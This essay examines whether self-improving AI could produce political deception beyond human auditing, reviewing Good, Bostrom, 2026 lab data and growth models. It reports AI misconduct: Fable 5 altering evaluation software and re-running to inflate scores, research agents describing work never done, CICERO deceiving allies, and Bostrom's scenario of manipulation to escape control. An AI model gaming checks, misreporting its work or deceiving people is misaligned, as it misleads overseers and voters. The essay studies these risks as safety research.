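# Why a self-improving general AI could produce political deception at a scale humans cannot track

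## What the argument claims and where it comes from

Recursive self-improvement is when an artificial intelligence (AI) system designs or trains a more capable successor, which then does the same. Researchers have discussed it since the 1960s, mostly as a question about scientific progress and human control of the machines. It also matters for politics, because voters rely on journalists, election officials, courts, and the staff of social media platforms to do much of the checking of who is addressing them and whether the message is true. These people work at human speed, and a self-improving AI system might produce convincing political falsehoods faster than all of them together could deal with.

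In plain words, the argument runs as follows. AI systems become able to do the research that makes AI better. Each generation then helps to build the next, so capability rises faster than it did when people did all the work. The more capable systems are also better at changing political opinions, with false claims as well as true ones. Somebody uses them for that purpose, or a system resorts to deceit in pursuit of a goal that nobody gave it. Those who expose political lies get better tools too, but their work speeds up less. Five premises carry the conclusion:

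- P1. AI can do the research that improves AI.
- P2. The loop runs fast, so that large gains arrive before institutions have had time to adapt.
- P3. The gains carry over to political persuasion, including persuasion by falsehood.
- P4. The system, or the people who operate it, would use this ability to deceive.
- P5. The work of exposing deception grows more slowly than the deception.
- Conclusion. Political deception would reach a scale that humans cannot track.

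The conclusion in this form requires all five premises, so it can be doubtful even if each premise is plausible. Someone who puts 80% on each premise, given that the earlier ones hold, should put about 33% on all five together; 90% on each gives about 59%. These figures are illustrative and cover only this route to the conclusion. A weaker argument starts at P3. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* speculates about whether AI tools for persuasion will improve faster than the countermeasures, which could happen without general AI or self-improvement. Doubts about P1 and P2 are therefore reasons to expect a slower and perhaps smaller danger, but not to rule it out.

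### The terms

A general AI is a system that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Such a system would not necessarily be able to improve itself, and a self-improving system would not necessarily be general. One system might be excellent at AI research but poor at politics, while another might have broad human-level skill but lack the computing power to build anything better. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the end point of self-improvement as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that AI had not reached it. AI development can be partly automated to many different degrees before that point.

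Persuasion means changing what someone believes or supports, by true or false means. *AI Deception* (Park and colleagues, 2023) defines deception more narrowly, as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The word "systematic" excludes isolated errors, so a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date has misinformed the voter but not deceived them, unless the mistake is part of a pattern that serves another outcome, such as winning a game or pleasing the user. The definition leaves open whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions as people do. Park and colleagues look at whether we would call its behaviour deceptive in a human.

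One of the main examples is CICERO, which Meta built to play Diplomacy, a board game about making alliances, and trained to be largely honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised to defend England there, and then told Germany it was ready to attack.

A message can persuade without deceiving. A campaign that shows a voter an accurate table of tax rates, for example, may change a vote without creating a false belief. A message made up entirely of true sentences can still deceive if the choice of facts gives readers a false picture. An influence operation, meaning an organised campaign that hides its source or purpose to shift political opinion, can deceive even when everything it says about policy is correct, because its readers form a false belief about who is speaking or how many people agree. An experiment that records how far a conversation changes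 people's opinions therefore measures persuasion, and researchers need a separate check to determine whether falsehood caused the change.

Auditing means finding deceptive political material, tracing its source, showing that it is false, and acting on it, for instance by publishing a correction or closing accounts.

### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of a machine that improves machines goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a baby and then of a baby Newton, and giving it an education that covered its own workings. The machine would then design a larger and much more economical successor. Good expected "explosive" scientific progress to follow, meaning progress far faster than any before it, and guessed that this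 would happen in 1978.

In the same essay, Good thought that machines with the right motivation could make "useful political and economic suggestions", partly to cope with the overpopulation and unemployment that the machines themselves would cause. He added that the suggestions would have to be sensible and come in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". The remark reads like a joke, but it implies that a machine's political influence would depend on its standing with the audience as well as on its being right. A deceptive machine could use that standing to make people believe false claims.

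Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, turned the sketch into a short deduction. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*). Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, and he opened the paper by claiming that human survival depended on building it early.

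This deduction makes P3 true by definition, since a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity also surpasses them at political persuasion. Real AI systems are better at some activities than others, so P3 needs evidence in their case. The deduction supports P2 even less. Even if a machine can design a better one, the design might take a long time, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but he didn't estimate its speed. Both dates he predicted for such a machine passed without one, which counts against his forecasts more than against the deduction.

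Eliezer Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, described the mechanism in more detail in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002). He used the name "seed AI" for a system designed to understand, modify and improve itself. He divided any process of improvement into an improver and the material it works on. Evolution shaped the genes of early humans, and human brains later built up culture, but in both cases the improver stayed much the same while the material grew richer. Yudkowsky called such processes weakly self-improving. In a strongly self-improving process, the improver also gets better, so it does the next round of work more effectively.

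He cautioned that self-improvement yields little until the system has some real intelligence to apply, that programmers dominate the early stages, and that one round of gains need not make another possible. He also argued that the growth of human culture gives no basis for assuming that a seed AI would improve at least exponentially early on, or at most exponentially later. One of his stages of development is especially useful for judging P1. In that stage, the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity, so a great deal of labour can pass to machines before the AI can drive its own improvement.

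The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the link to manipulation explicit in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes six abilities that would matter to an AI system seeking control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists them as intelligence amplification, strategizing, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. A system capable of intelligence amplification can make itself more intelligent and so acquire the other abilities. For example, it might use strong AI research skills to build the social skills it lacks. Social manipulation would then help it escape human control, win support and steer people towards the actions it favours.

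Bostrom counts an ability as one of these "superpowers" only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation, a standard far above out-arguing one expert. P3 requires only gains large enough to strain the people who do the auditing.

The guide quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring an equally large gain in power. Brains grew enormously before humans appeared without having that effect, and a supercomputer's advantage over us might be like an elephant's over a mouse. In politics, voters may resist a brilliant persuader about as well as a competent one, because party loyalty and inattention do not yield to better arguments. Bostrom's point that research skill can produce social skill does not answer this objection, because the system could acquire social skill and still achieve little with it.

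Bostrom also separated ability from motive. The argument map *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* lists one thesis about how a superintelligence could bring people under its control, and another that its abilities would not determine its goals. P3 and P4 follow the same division.

### The argument in 2026

Anthropic's essay, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, connects these older ideas to the company's figures on the share of its engineering work that AI already does. It describes three futures. In the first, progress stalls, which Favaro and Clark consider unlikely. In the second, AI does most of the development work while people still set research directions and judge results, and a company of 100 people could do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. In the third, AI systems build their successors themselves.

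Favaro and Clark's warning about politics applies to the future in which people are still in charge of the research. In that future, they write, influence operations could use the new productivity to manipulate every person in a different way, "at a scale no human team could match". Their worry about full self-improvement is instead that rare faults in the models' behaviour could compound from one generation to the next until people lose control.

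Anthropic's political warning thus depends only on there being capable AI labour and someone willing to direct it, a situation the company thinks we are probably heading into. It does not require a closed loop or an intelligence explosion. The warning is thin evidence, because it takes up only part of one sentence, alongside a mention of authoritarian surveillance, and no figures support it. Newsrooms and election authorities could also use AI to multiply their efforts, so the argument depends heavily on P5.

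### Who does the deceiving

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports research by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that frontier AI is more persuasive than expert humans in conversation. They think it remains to be seen how, where and "on whose behalf" this ability will be used, and P4 allows two answers.

In the malicious-use version, a government, a party or a private group directs the system to spread a false belief. In the loss-of-control version, the system deceives to bring about outcomes that its training led it to pursue and that no operator chose. Park and colleagues make a similar distinction, with election tampering under malicious use and the deception of safety tests under loss of control.

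Human operators have budgets, staff and accounts, so investigators can trace payments or find witnesses, and courts can punish someone. A system acting for itself might leave fewer traces of that kind, but it would first have to get past the developers who train and test it. Past influence operations are evidence about malicious use, while experiments on the motives of AI systems are evidence about loss of control, so a strong case for one adds little support for the other.

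Some cases fall between the two versions. Suppose a campaign asks a system to win votes without mentioning honesty. If false claims win more votes, the system may produce them, much as CICERO lied when playing Diplomacy although Meta wanted it to be honest. The campaign would have chosen the aim without asking for the lies. Park and colleagues also describe harms that nobody directs, such as chatbots entrenching false beliefs by agreeing with users who already hold them. These fall outside both versions, though they would add to the auditors' work.

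### What "cannot track" means

The phrase "at a scale humans cannot track" can mean that the deceptive items are too numerous to read, too well hidden to find, or too hard to disprove.

Volume is the most obvious problem. If 50 million voters each received one tailored message a day, and a checker could judge one a minute for eight hours, reading everything would take about 104,000 checkers. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (2025) argues that language models and autonomous agents now let influence campaigns reach unprecedented scale and precision. But volume alone is also the easiest problem to handle. An auditor who can draw a random sample of 1,000 messages can estimate the deceptive share to within about three percentage points, however many messages there are, though this wouldn't identify every deceptive message.

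Auditors can sample only material they can access. A message may reach a single voter in a private conversation, or come from a false persona that looks like any other user. Precise targeting makes deception easier to hide, because a claim that only one person sees may never reach anyone who knows it is false.

In other cases the auditor has the message, and perhaps the sender's name, but cannot show that the claim is false. Predictions, allegations about secret motives and misleading selections of true facts are all hard to disprove. Fast scientific change could make this worse. The online essay *beware epistemic collapse* argues that a century of progress within a decade could break down humanity's ways of deciding what is true, as discoveries overturn basic beliefs faster than people can adjust. A false claim might then look no stranger than a true one. The essay grants that AI fact-checking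 would bring benefits.

Auditing may stay slow even with better tools. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, holds that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit the pace of the whole. Suppose software takes over 80% of the work of an audit and does it 100 times faster, while human judgement accounts for the other 20%. The whole audit then runs only about 4.8 times faster. Anthropic has met this limit in its own work, where the growing flow of code has made human review a bottleneck. The political case is harder because democracies do not hold speech back until someone has checked it, as a software company can with code, so unchecked material reaches voters when auditing falls behind.

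## Checking how much AI already does to improve AI

P1, the premise that AI can do the research that improves AI, covers several kinds of work. Suppose a lab wants its next model to make fewer mistakes in long calculations. Somebody first has to decide to spend money on this problem rather than others. Somebody then has to think of a remedy, perhaps a new kind of training data, and design an experiment to test it. Engineers write the code, run it on expensive chips and fix what breaks. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the improvement is real and would carry over to a larger model, and decide whether to continue.

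At the leading companies, AI systems now write most of the code and do much of the work of running experiments, and they have become good at designing experiments once a person has set the goal. People still choose the questions and decide which results to trust. Whether P1 is true therefore depends on how much of the process AI must take over. On a weak reading, P1 is true if AI does most of the labour and so speeds up the people who direct it. On a strong reading, AI must also direct the work, because otherwise every round of improvement still has to wait for people.

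*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, breaks the work down further into more than sixty tasks. It rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task from start to finish with little or no human involvement. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are subjective. It drew up the list because forecasters tend to extend whatever trend is easiest to measure, and a benchmark with rising scores may cover only a few of these tasks.

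### What the companies count

In May 2026, Anthropic attributed to Claude more than 80% of the code it merged (accepted into its shared software). The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding tool. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The 80% figure is probably too low, since Anthropic's tracking misses some of Claude's code and the rest includes files that no person wrote. But Anthropic calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

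Lines of code can greatly overstate how much AI speeds up research. Suppose that writing code takes up 40% of the time in a research project, and choosing, designing and judging take up the rest. If AI makes the writing eight times faster and changes nothing else, the project takes 65% of the time it used to, so the team works about 1.5 times faster. If its engineers merge eight times as much code in the same period, they are producing about five times as much code per project. Some of that extra code may be valuable and some may be padding, but counting lines doesn't distinguish between them.

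Some of it is also work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that a person would have needed four years, but Anthropic would never have assigned anyone to the job, so it didn't save four years of labour. In March, the company asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with no AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, because developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

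In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 workdays of AI agents for every workday of human labour. AI agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. The company says it now has an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

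OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. High-level planning also made up a minimal share of the text that its agents produced, but this is weaker evidence that people direct the research. A research question fits into a sentence, while the code to answer it may run to thousands of lines, so planning would be a small part of the agents' output even if they did all the planning.

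### Reaching a goal that people have set

Anthropic gives each new model the same code, which trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, so this result doesn't imply that a real training run would speed up 52 times. The comparison between models is still fair, and it shows a very large gain in one year.

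In another project, Anthropic let a group of agents work on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It measured progress by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, and they proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves.

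The two sides put in unequal effort. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, around ten times what two people work in a week, and used about $18,000 of computing, which is still cheap for a lab. Two other limits are more serious. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. A researcher trying to improve those models would have had to notice the failure and decide what to try next.

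Anthropic has also tested how well models choose the next step in research. It collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview.

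These moments favour the model because Anthropic chose ones where the human had erred. In a second set of 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. If the 64% and 20% win rates held in everyday work, researchers would have to err at more than two thirds of such moments for the model to beat them more than half the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is progress on hard cases, but the test does not show that AI chooses research steps better than the people it works with.

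### Giving an agent the whole project

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tried to test all the stages at once with what they call shadow evaluations. An agent receives the central question of a good paper that is not yet public, so it cannot look up the answer. It works on the question and writes up its own answer. The paper's original authors, who have spent months on the same question, then grade the result as if they were reviewing it for a conference.

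They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about whether developers can control a language model's personality traits by adjusting its weights. The other was about an alarm that goes off when a model for spreadsheet-like data becomes less accurate because the incoming data has changed. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to run the model, extra money for experiments, and access to the open web.

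The graders rejected both papers, giving the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6, but other parts of the work impressed them. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no human help, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors. The agents' first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with.

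The agents struggled when those ideas failed. Kirgis and colleagues describe five weaknesses, starting with poor judgement about what makes research good enough to publish. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and treated the failures as findings. In the alarm project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found none that worked, and concluded that no working signal existed. The grader Viet Nguyen called this conclusion "a huge leap".

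The agents were also uncreative in responding to criticism. AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults as the human graders, but the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. The agent in the alarm project discarded six approaches in the first 14 hours, then kept the same approach for the remaining 110.

The last two weaknesses were poor use of time and money and failure to follow instructions. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. The agent on the personality project planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents lost track of rules they had acknowledged early on, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

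Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, to check whether their setup had caused the earlier poor results. This agent found a realistic dataset, which the earlier agents had mostly failed to do. But it spent its whole $3,000 budget in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left, and made no original contribution.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, had solved the same problem in their own way, and were co-authors of the evaluation, whose core team includes people who doubt that runaway self-improvement is near. These factors could have lowered the grades, but they are unlikely to explain the whole result, because the agents' own reviewers never recommended acceptance either, although those reviewers might have rejected anything. The instructions also required a paper, so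 an agent could not simply report that it had found nothing. The study is good evidence that agents of mid-2026 could fail badly at open-ended research, but it can't show how often they do.

### Results from newer models

In the later *TasteVal* tests, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated experiment design from coding. The model under test only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same one in every run, wrote and ran the code. They recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions on eight AI research tasks, with at least two per task, and used the best human attempt as the standard.

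Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best experts needed 2.3 times as much computing as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model's advantage might be only slight. By this measure, the leading models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The newer models were mainly reaching good results with less computing. Their final scores relative to the experts doubled only about every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

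Poor time management, one of the weaknesses from the shadow evaluations, also looks less severe in Opus 5.5. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), a test of building AI systems to a clear specification, the model's systems matched or surpassed human-built versions, partly because it managed its time well. It had its main training run going after 44 minutes and lowered the learning rate on a schedule tied to the clock, so that training would finish before the deadline. Opus 4.8 had shown little of this planning in August.

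Both tests fix the problem in advance and give quick feedback on success. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, set a task that required more invention. They gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to devise a new method of post-training, the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from a large body of text. They compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and the two models had not seen.

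After Owen and Bye adjusted for its slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by borrowing older techniques. Fable 5 achieved none of it. The comparison is harsh because the standard is a single human success, which most researchers trying to invent a training method would not match either. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also fell short, even though their training data probably included the published paper, so they still had difficulty carrying out a known idea.

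The two models also inflated their results. They repeated almost identical training runs so that luck would make a useless method look better, and Fable 5 described some of its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) describes runs in which Fable 5 altered the official evaluation software, raising the reported score without improving the model. In *Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026), nine leading agents wrote 135 follow-up papers to work in physics, chemistry and other sciences. None met all the conditions the scientists had set, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its records.

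Agents do not always cheat. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their runs, and Jaffe and Sherburn found none in the official entries of the newest models they tested. But a lab that cannot tell real gains from inflated ones has to check every result, which makes human review a bottleneck. If the lab let the AI check the results instead, it could build the next model on a false gain.

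### Proofs, and the choice of what to prove

A defender of P1 can reply that these failures are weak evidence of what AI can do, given its results in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. These systems can plainly have new ideas and develop them through long chains of reasoning, so a general lack of inventiveness is a poor explanation for the rejected papers.

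The counterargument is that a machine can check a proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) reports that its models found the local smoothing proof on October 18 and by the next day had translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. Ten thousand agents can therefore each try a different approach, and discarding the ones that fail doesn't require good judgement. No program can similarly confirm that a research question is worth a year of a lab's computing budget.

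Mathematicians had also picked these problems and stated them exactly. There is a dispute over how much of the method the Navier–Stokes agents found on their own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, while OpenAI denies having seen that work.

This reply applies to only some AI research, because a good part of the work can be scored almost as cleanly as a proof. A program can time a training run or measure how well a model predicts text it has never seen. The successes in mathematics are relevant evidence for that part, and Anthropic's 52-fold speedup fits them well. They are much weaker evidence about whether AI can choose a research direction or know when to abandon one.

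### Bounded and open-ended improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what each system improves and how far people remain involved. It distinguishes bounded self-refinement from open-ended self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, a system gets better according to a fixed external standard, such as a set of software tests. In open-ended self-improvement, the system also changes the standard, or the process by which it improves, and nothing outside the system keeps either fixed. An agent that makes training code faster is doing bounded self-refinement. It would be doing open-ended self-improvement if it decided that speed no longer mattered, invented a different test of a good model and rebuilt itself to pass that test.

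Nearly all the papers concern bounded self-refinement, usually with an automatic score and a person who audits the outcome. Many describe only a model revising its own answers, which doesn't produce a successor. In a smaller survey of 45 self-improving systems, *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) similarly found that 69% relied on a target that a machine can check.

Chen and colleagues rank the possible standards by how trustworthy they are, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's unaided opinion of its own work at the bottom. Systems have improved most where the standard is near the top. A model that relies only on its own opinion may reinforce its errors or learn to produce work that a faulty judge rates highly. Better checks could let AI do more research, including some work that people now say takes judgement. They would not on their own settle which problems deserve attention, which Chen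 and colleagues treat as a separate and earlier difficulty.

The survey's sample is weighted towards recent work, and one person sorted it. A more important limitation for P1 is that the most advanced systems are inside companies, and outsiders see only what those companies publish. Still, Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial reasons to advertise a closed loop, and both say they do not have one.

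On the evidence up to December 2026, the weak reading of P1 is true at the leading labs, but the strong reading is not yet true. How much this gap matters depends on how AI progress happens. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a few people choosing directions could keep a very large amount of AI labour usefully busy. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much frontier work depends on open-ended research. Someone who accepts only the weak reading should still expect AI to speed up its own development, but at a pace limited by human decisions and the supply of computing power.

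## Calculating how fast self-improvement could go

People still direct the research at the leading AI labs, so nobody has measured how fast the loop would run without them. Researchers instead test P2, the premise that the loop runs fast, by assuming that AI does all the research and calculating what would happen next. They usually hold compute (the computing power used to train, run and experiment on AI models) fixed, because chip factories and data centres take years to build, while a lab can use better software almost at once. If progress keeps accelerating even on fixed compute, they call it a software intelligence explosion.

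These calculations depend on two opposing effects. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further one takes more work. The balance depends on the returns to research, or r. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a group that studies AI strategy, defines r as the number of times software doubles when cumulative research doubles.

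### The growth model

Let A stand for software efficiency, the amount of AI work that a lab gets out of a given amount of compute. Let Q stand for all the research effort so far. The model has two equations:

- A = Q^r, in units that make A and Q both start at 1.
- New research effort per month = c × A, where c is a constant. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

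The length of each doubling follows in four steps:

1. For A to double, Q has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). At r = 1 total research has to double, and at r = 2 it has to grow by only 41%.
2. The next doubling multiplies Q by the same factor from a higher starting point, so it takes 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the last one.
3. Software is now twice as efficient, so the AI researchers supply that effort twice as fast.
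4. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

If r is above 1, this ratio is below 1 and progress accelerates. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same amount of time. If r is below 1, progress continues but slows. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes four months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Five doublings (32 times) | Ten doublings (about 1,000 times) |
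|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 13 months | 39.5 months | 214 months |
| 1 | 1 | 4 months | 20 months | 40 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 2.5 months | 16 months | 25 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 1 month | 11 months | 13 months |

Crossing the threshold makes little difference over five doublings, since an r of 1.2 instead of 1 saves only four months. Even at r = 0.7, software becomes 32 times as efficient within a four-year US presidential term. The value of r makes a much larger difference over ten doublings, which take just over a year at r = 2 and almost 18 years at r = 0.7. P2 requires only that large gains arrive before institutions have adapted, so it could be true without an explosion. Someone judging P2 needs to decide how large a gain would matter, as well as whether r exceeds 1.

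All these times also depend on how long the first doubling takes. If it took two months instead of four, every figure in months would halve. Four months is close to the recent trend. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of training every 4.5 months.

### Estimates of r

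Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) put r at about 1 in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They take the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard to fall to a third each year, and research inputs to roughly triple. If research inputs had only doubled, the same progress would give an r of 1.6, so the estimate depends heavily on what counts as research.

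Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, measured research in two ways. Counting published papers gave central estimates for r of 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. They also used OpenAI's staff numbers and spending on compute since 2022, and those figures give an r of about 0.96 for language models. The two results for language models are on opposite sides of the threshold.

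A count of papers about language leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections that researchers borrowed from computer vision for language models. OpenAI's figures leave out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists an estimated r of 0.83 for computer chess. For AI, it averages four measures of how fast efficiency has grown and estimates an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The fastest measure, based on the falling price of running models, would by itself give an r of about 1.4, and the slowest would give about 0.1.

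The slowest measure counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale. The analysis behind it accounts for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, of which only a factor of about 2.6 was independent of scale. Most of the rest came from changes such as the Transformer, which help far more in large training runs than in small ones, and labs were rapidly adding compute throughout this period. If future ideas also need ever larger training runs to produce large gains, r on fixed compute would be well below the historical estimates. However, most estimates also ignore gains from post-training and better tools, which biases them downward.

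Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's paper-based results for three fields, which gives an r of about 1.4. They calculate that the pace of progress would then rise tenfold in about 17 months, after which five weeks would bring as much progress as a year does today. But these results also imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. We would expect it to be less than twice as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work, and Ho and Whitfill call this feature of such estimates unrealistic. If doubling the researchers exactly doubled the pace and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

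The published estimates cluster around 1, with ranges wide enough to include both self-improvement that peters out and an intelligence explosion. They are good evidence against being certain of either outcome.

### While people still do part of the work

The simple model assumes that AI already does all the research and that enough mediocre researchers can equal one excellent researcher. Tadepalli drops both assumptions by separating capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do at all) from efficiency (the work it does per unit of compute on those tasks).

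An explosion in this model requires both capability and efficiency to improve quickly. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people slow overall progress. If only capability improves, the lab spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates the returns at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80%.

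Tadepalli warns that the 49% is only a share of draws from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, not the chance of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. The result about efficiency is more robust because it doesn't depend on exactly where either number falls relative to 1.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the self-improvement loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI capability with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, and they estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to it. If r is 1, the loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research productivity, which requires a gain of about 15% per point.

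Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8. Even if the company's researchers are right that their productivity rose fourfold, the gain averages only about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. But that average covers more than a year in which AI became much more useful for research. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, it would be 19% per point, which is above the threshold. The calculation suggests that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over the period as a whole, but it may have begun to.

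### Whether compute would hold the research back

Researchers need compute to test their ideas about AI models. A million AI systems doing research might spend most of their time waiting for results if they shared the chips that a few thousand people use today. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software intelligence explosion.

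Economists describe the problem with a production function, a formula for how much output a mix of inputs yields. Let L be research labour and K the compute for experiments, both starting at 1. With equal weights, research output is

F = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where the exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. If ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Output then approaches a ceiling of (½)^(1/ρ), however much labour the lab adds. At ρ = −1 the ceiling is 2, so unlimited AI labour can only double research output. At ρ = −0.2 the ceiling is 32.

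Economists often express the same property as the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). Labour and compute are substitutes if this elasticity is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Output with twice the labour | With 100 times the labour | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
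| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 0.61 | 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no ceiling |

Once research output reaches a ceiling, better software no longer speeds up the research. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last, or 1.8 times at r = 1.2. Any value of ρ below zero would therefore eventually end the explosion, but a ceiling of 32 allows a large burst of progress first, while a ceiling of 2 allows hardly any.

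Equal weights may overstate labour's share. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two thirds of OpenAI's research spending goes on compute, and with that weight the two ceilings fall from 2 and 32 to 1.5 and 7.6. At ρ = 0 there is no ceiling, but r is multiplied by labour's share, which is now only a third. That would bring all their estimates of r below 1, including the 1.89 for language models.

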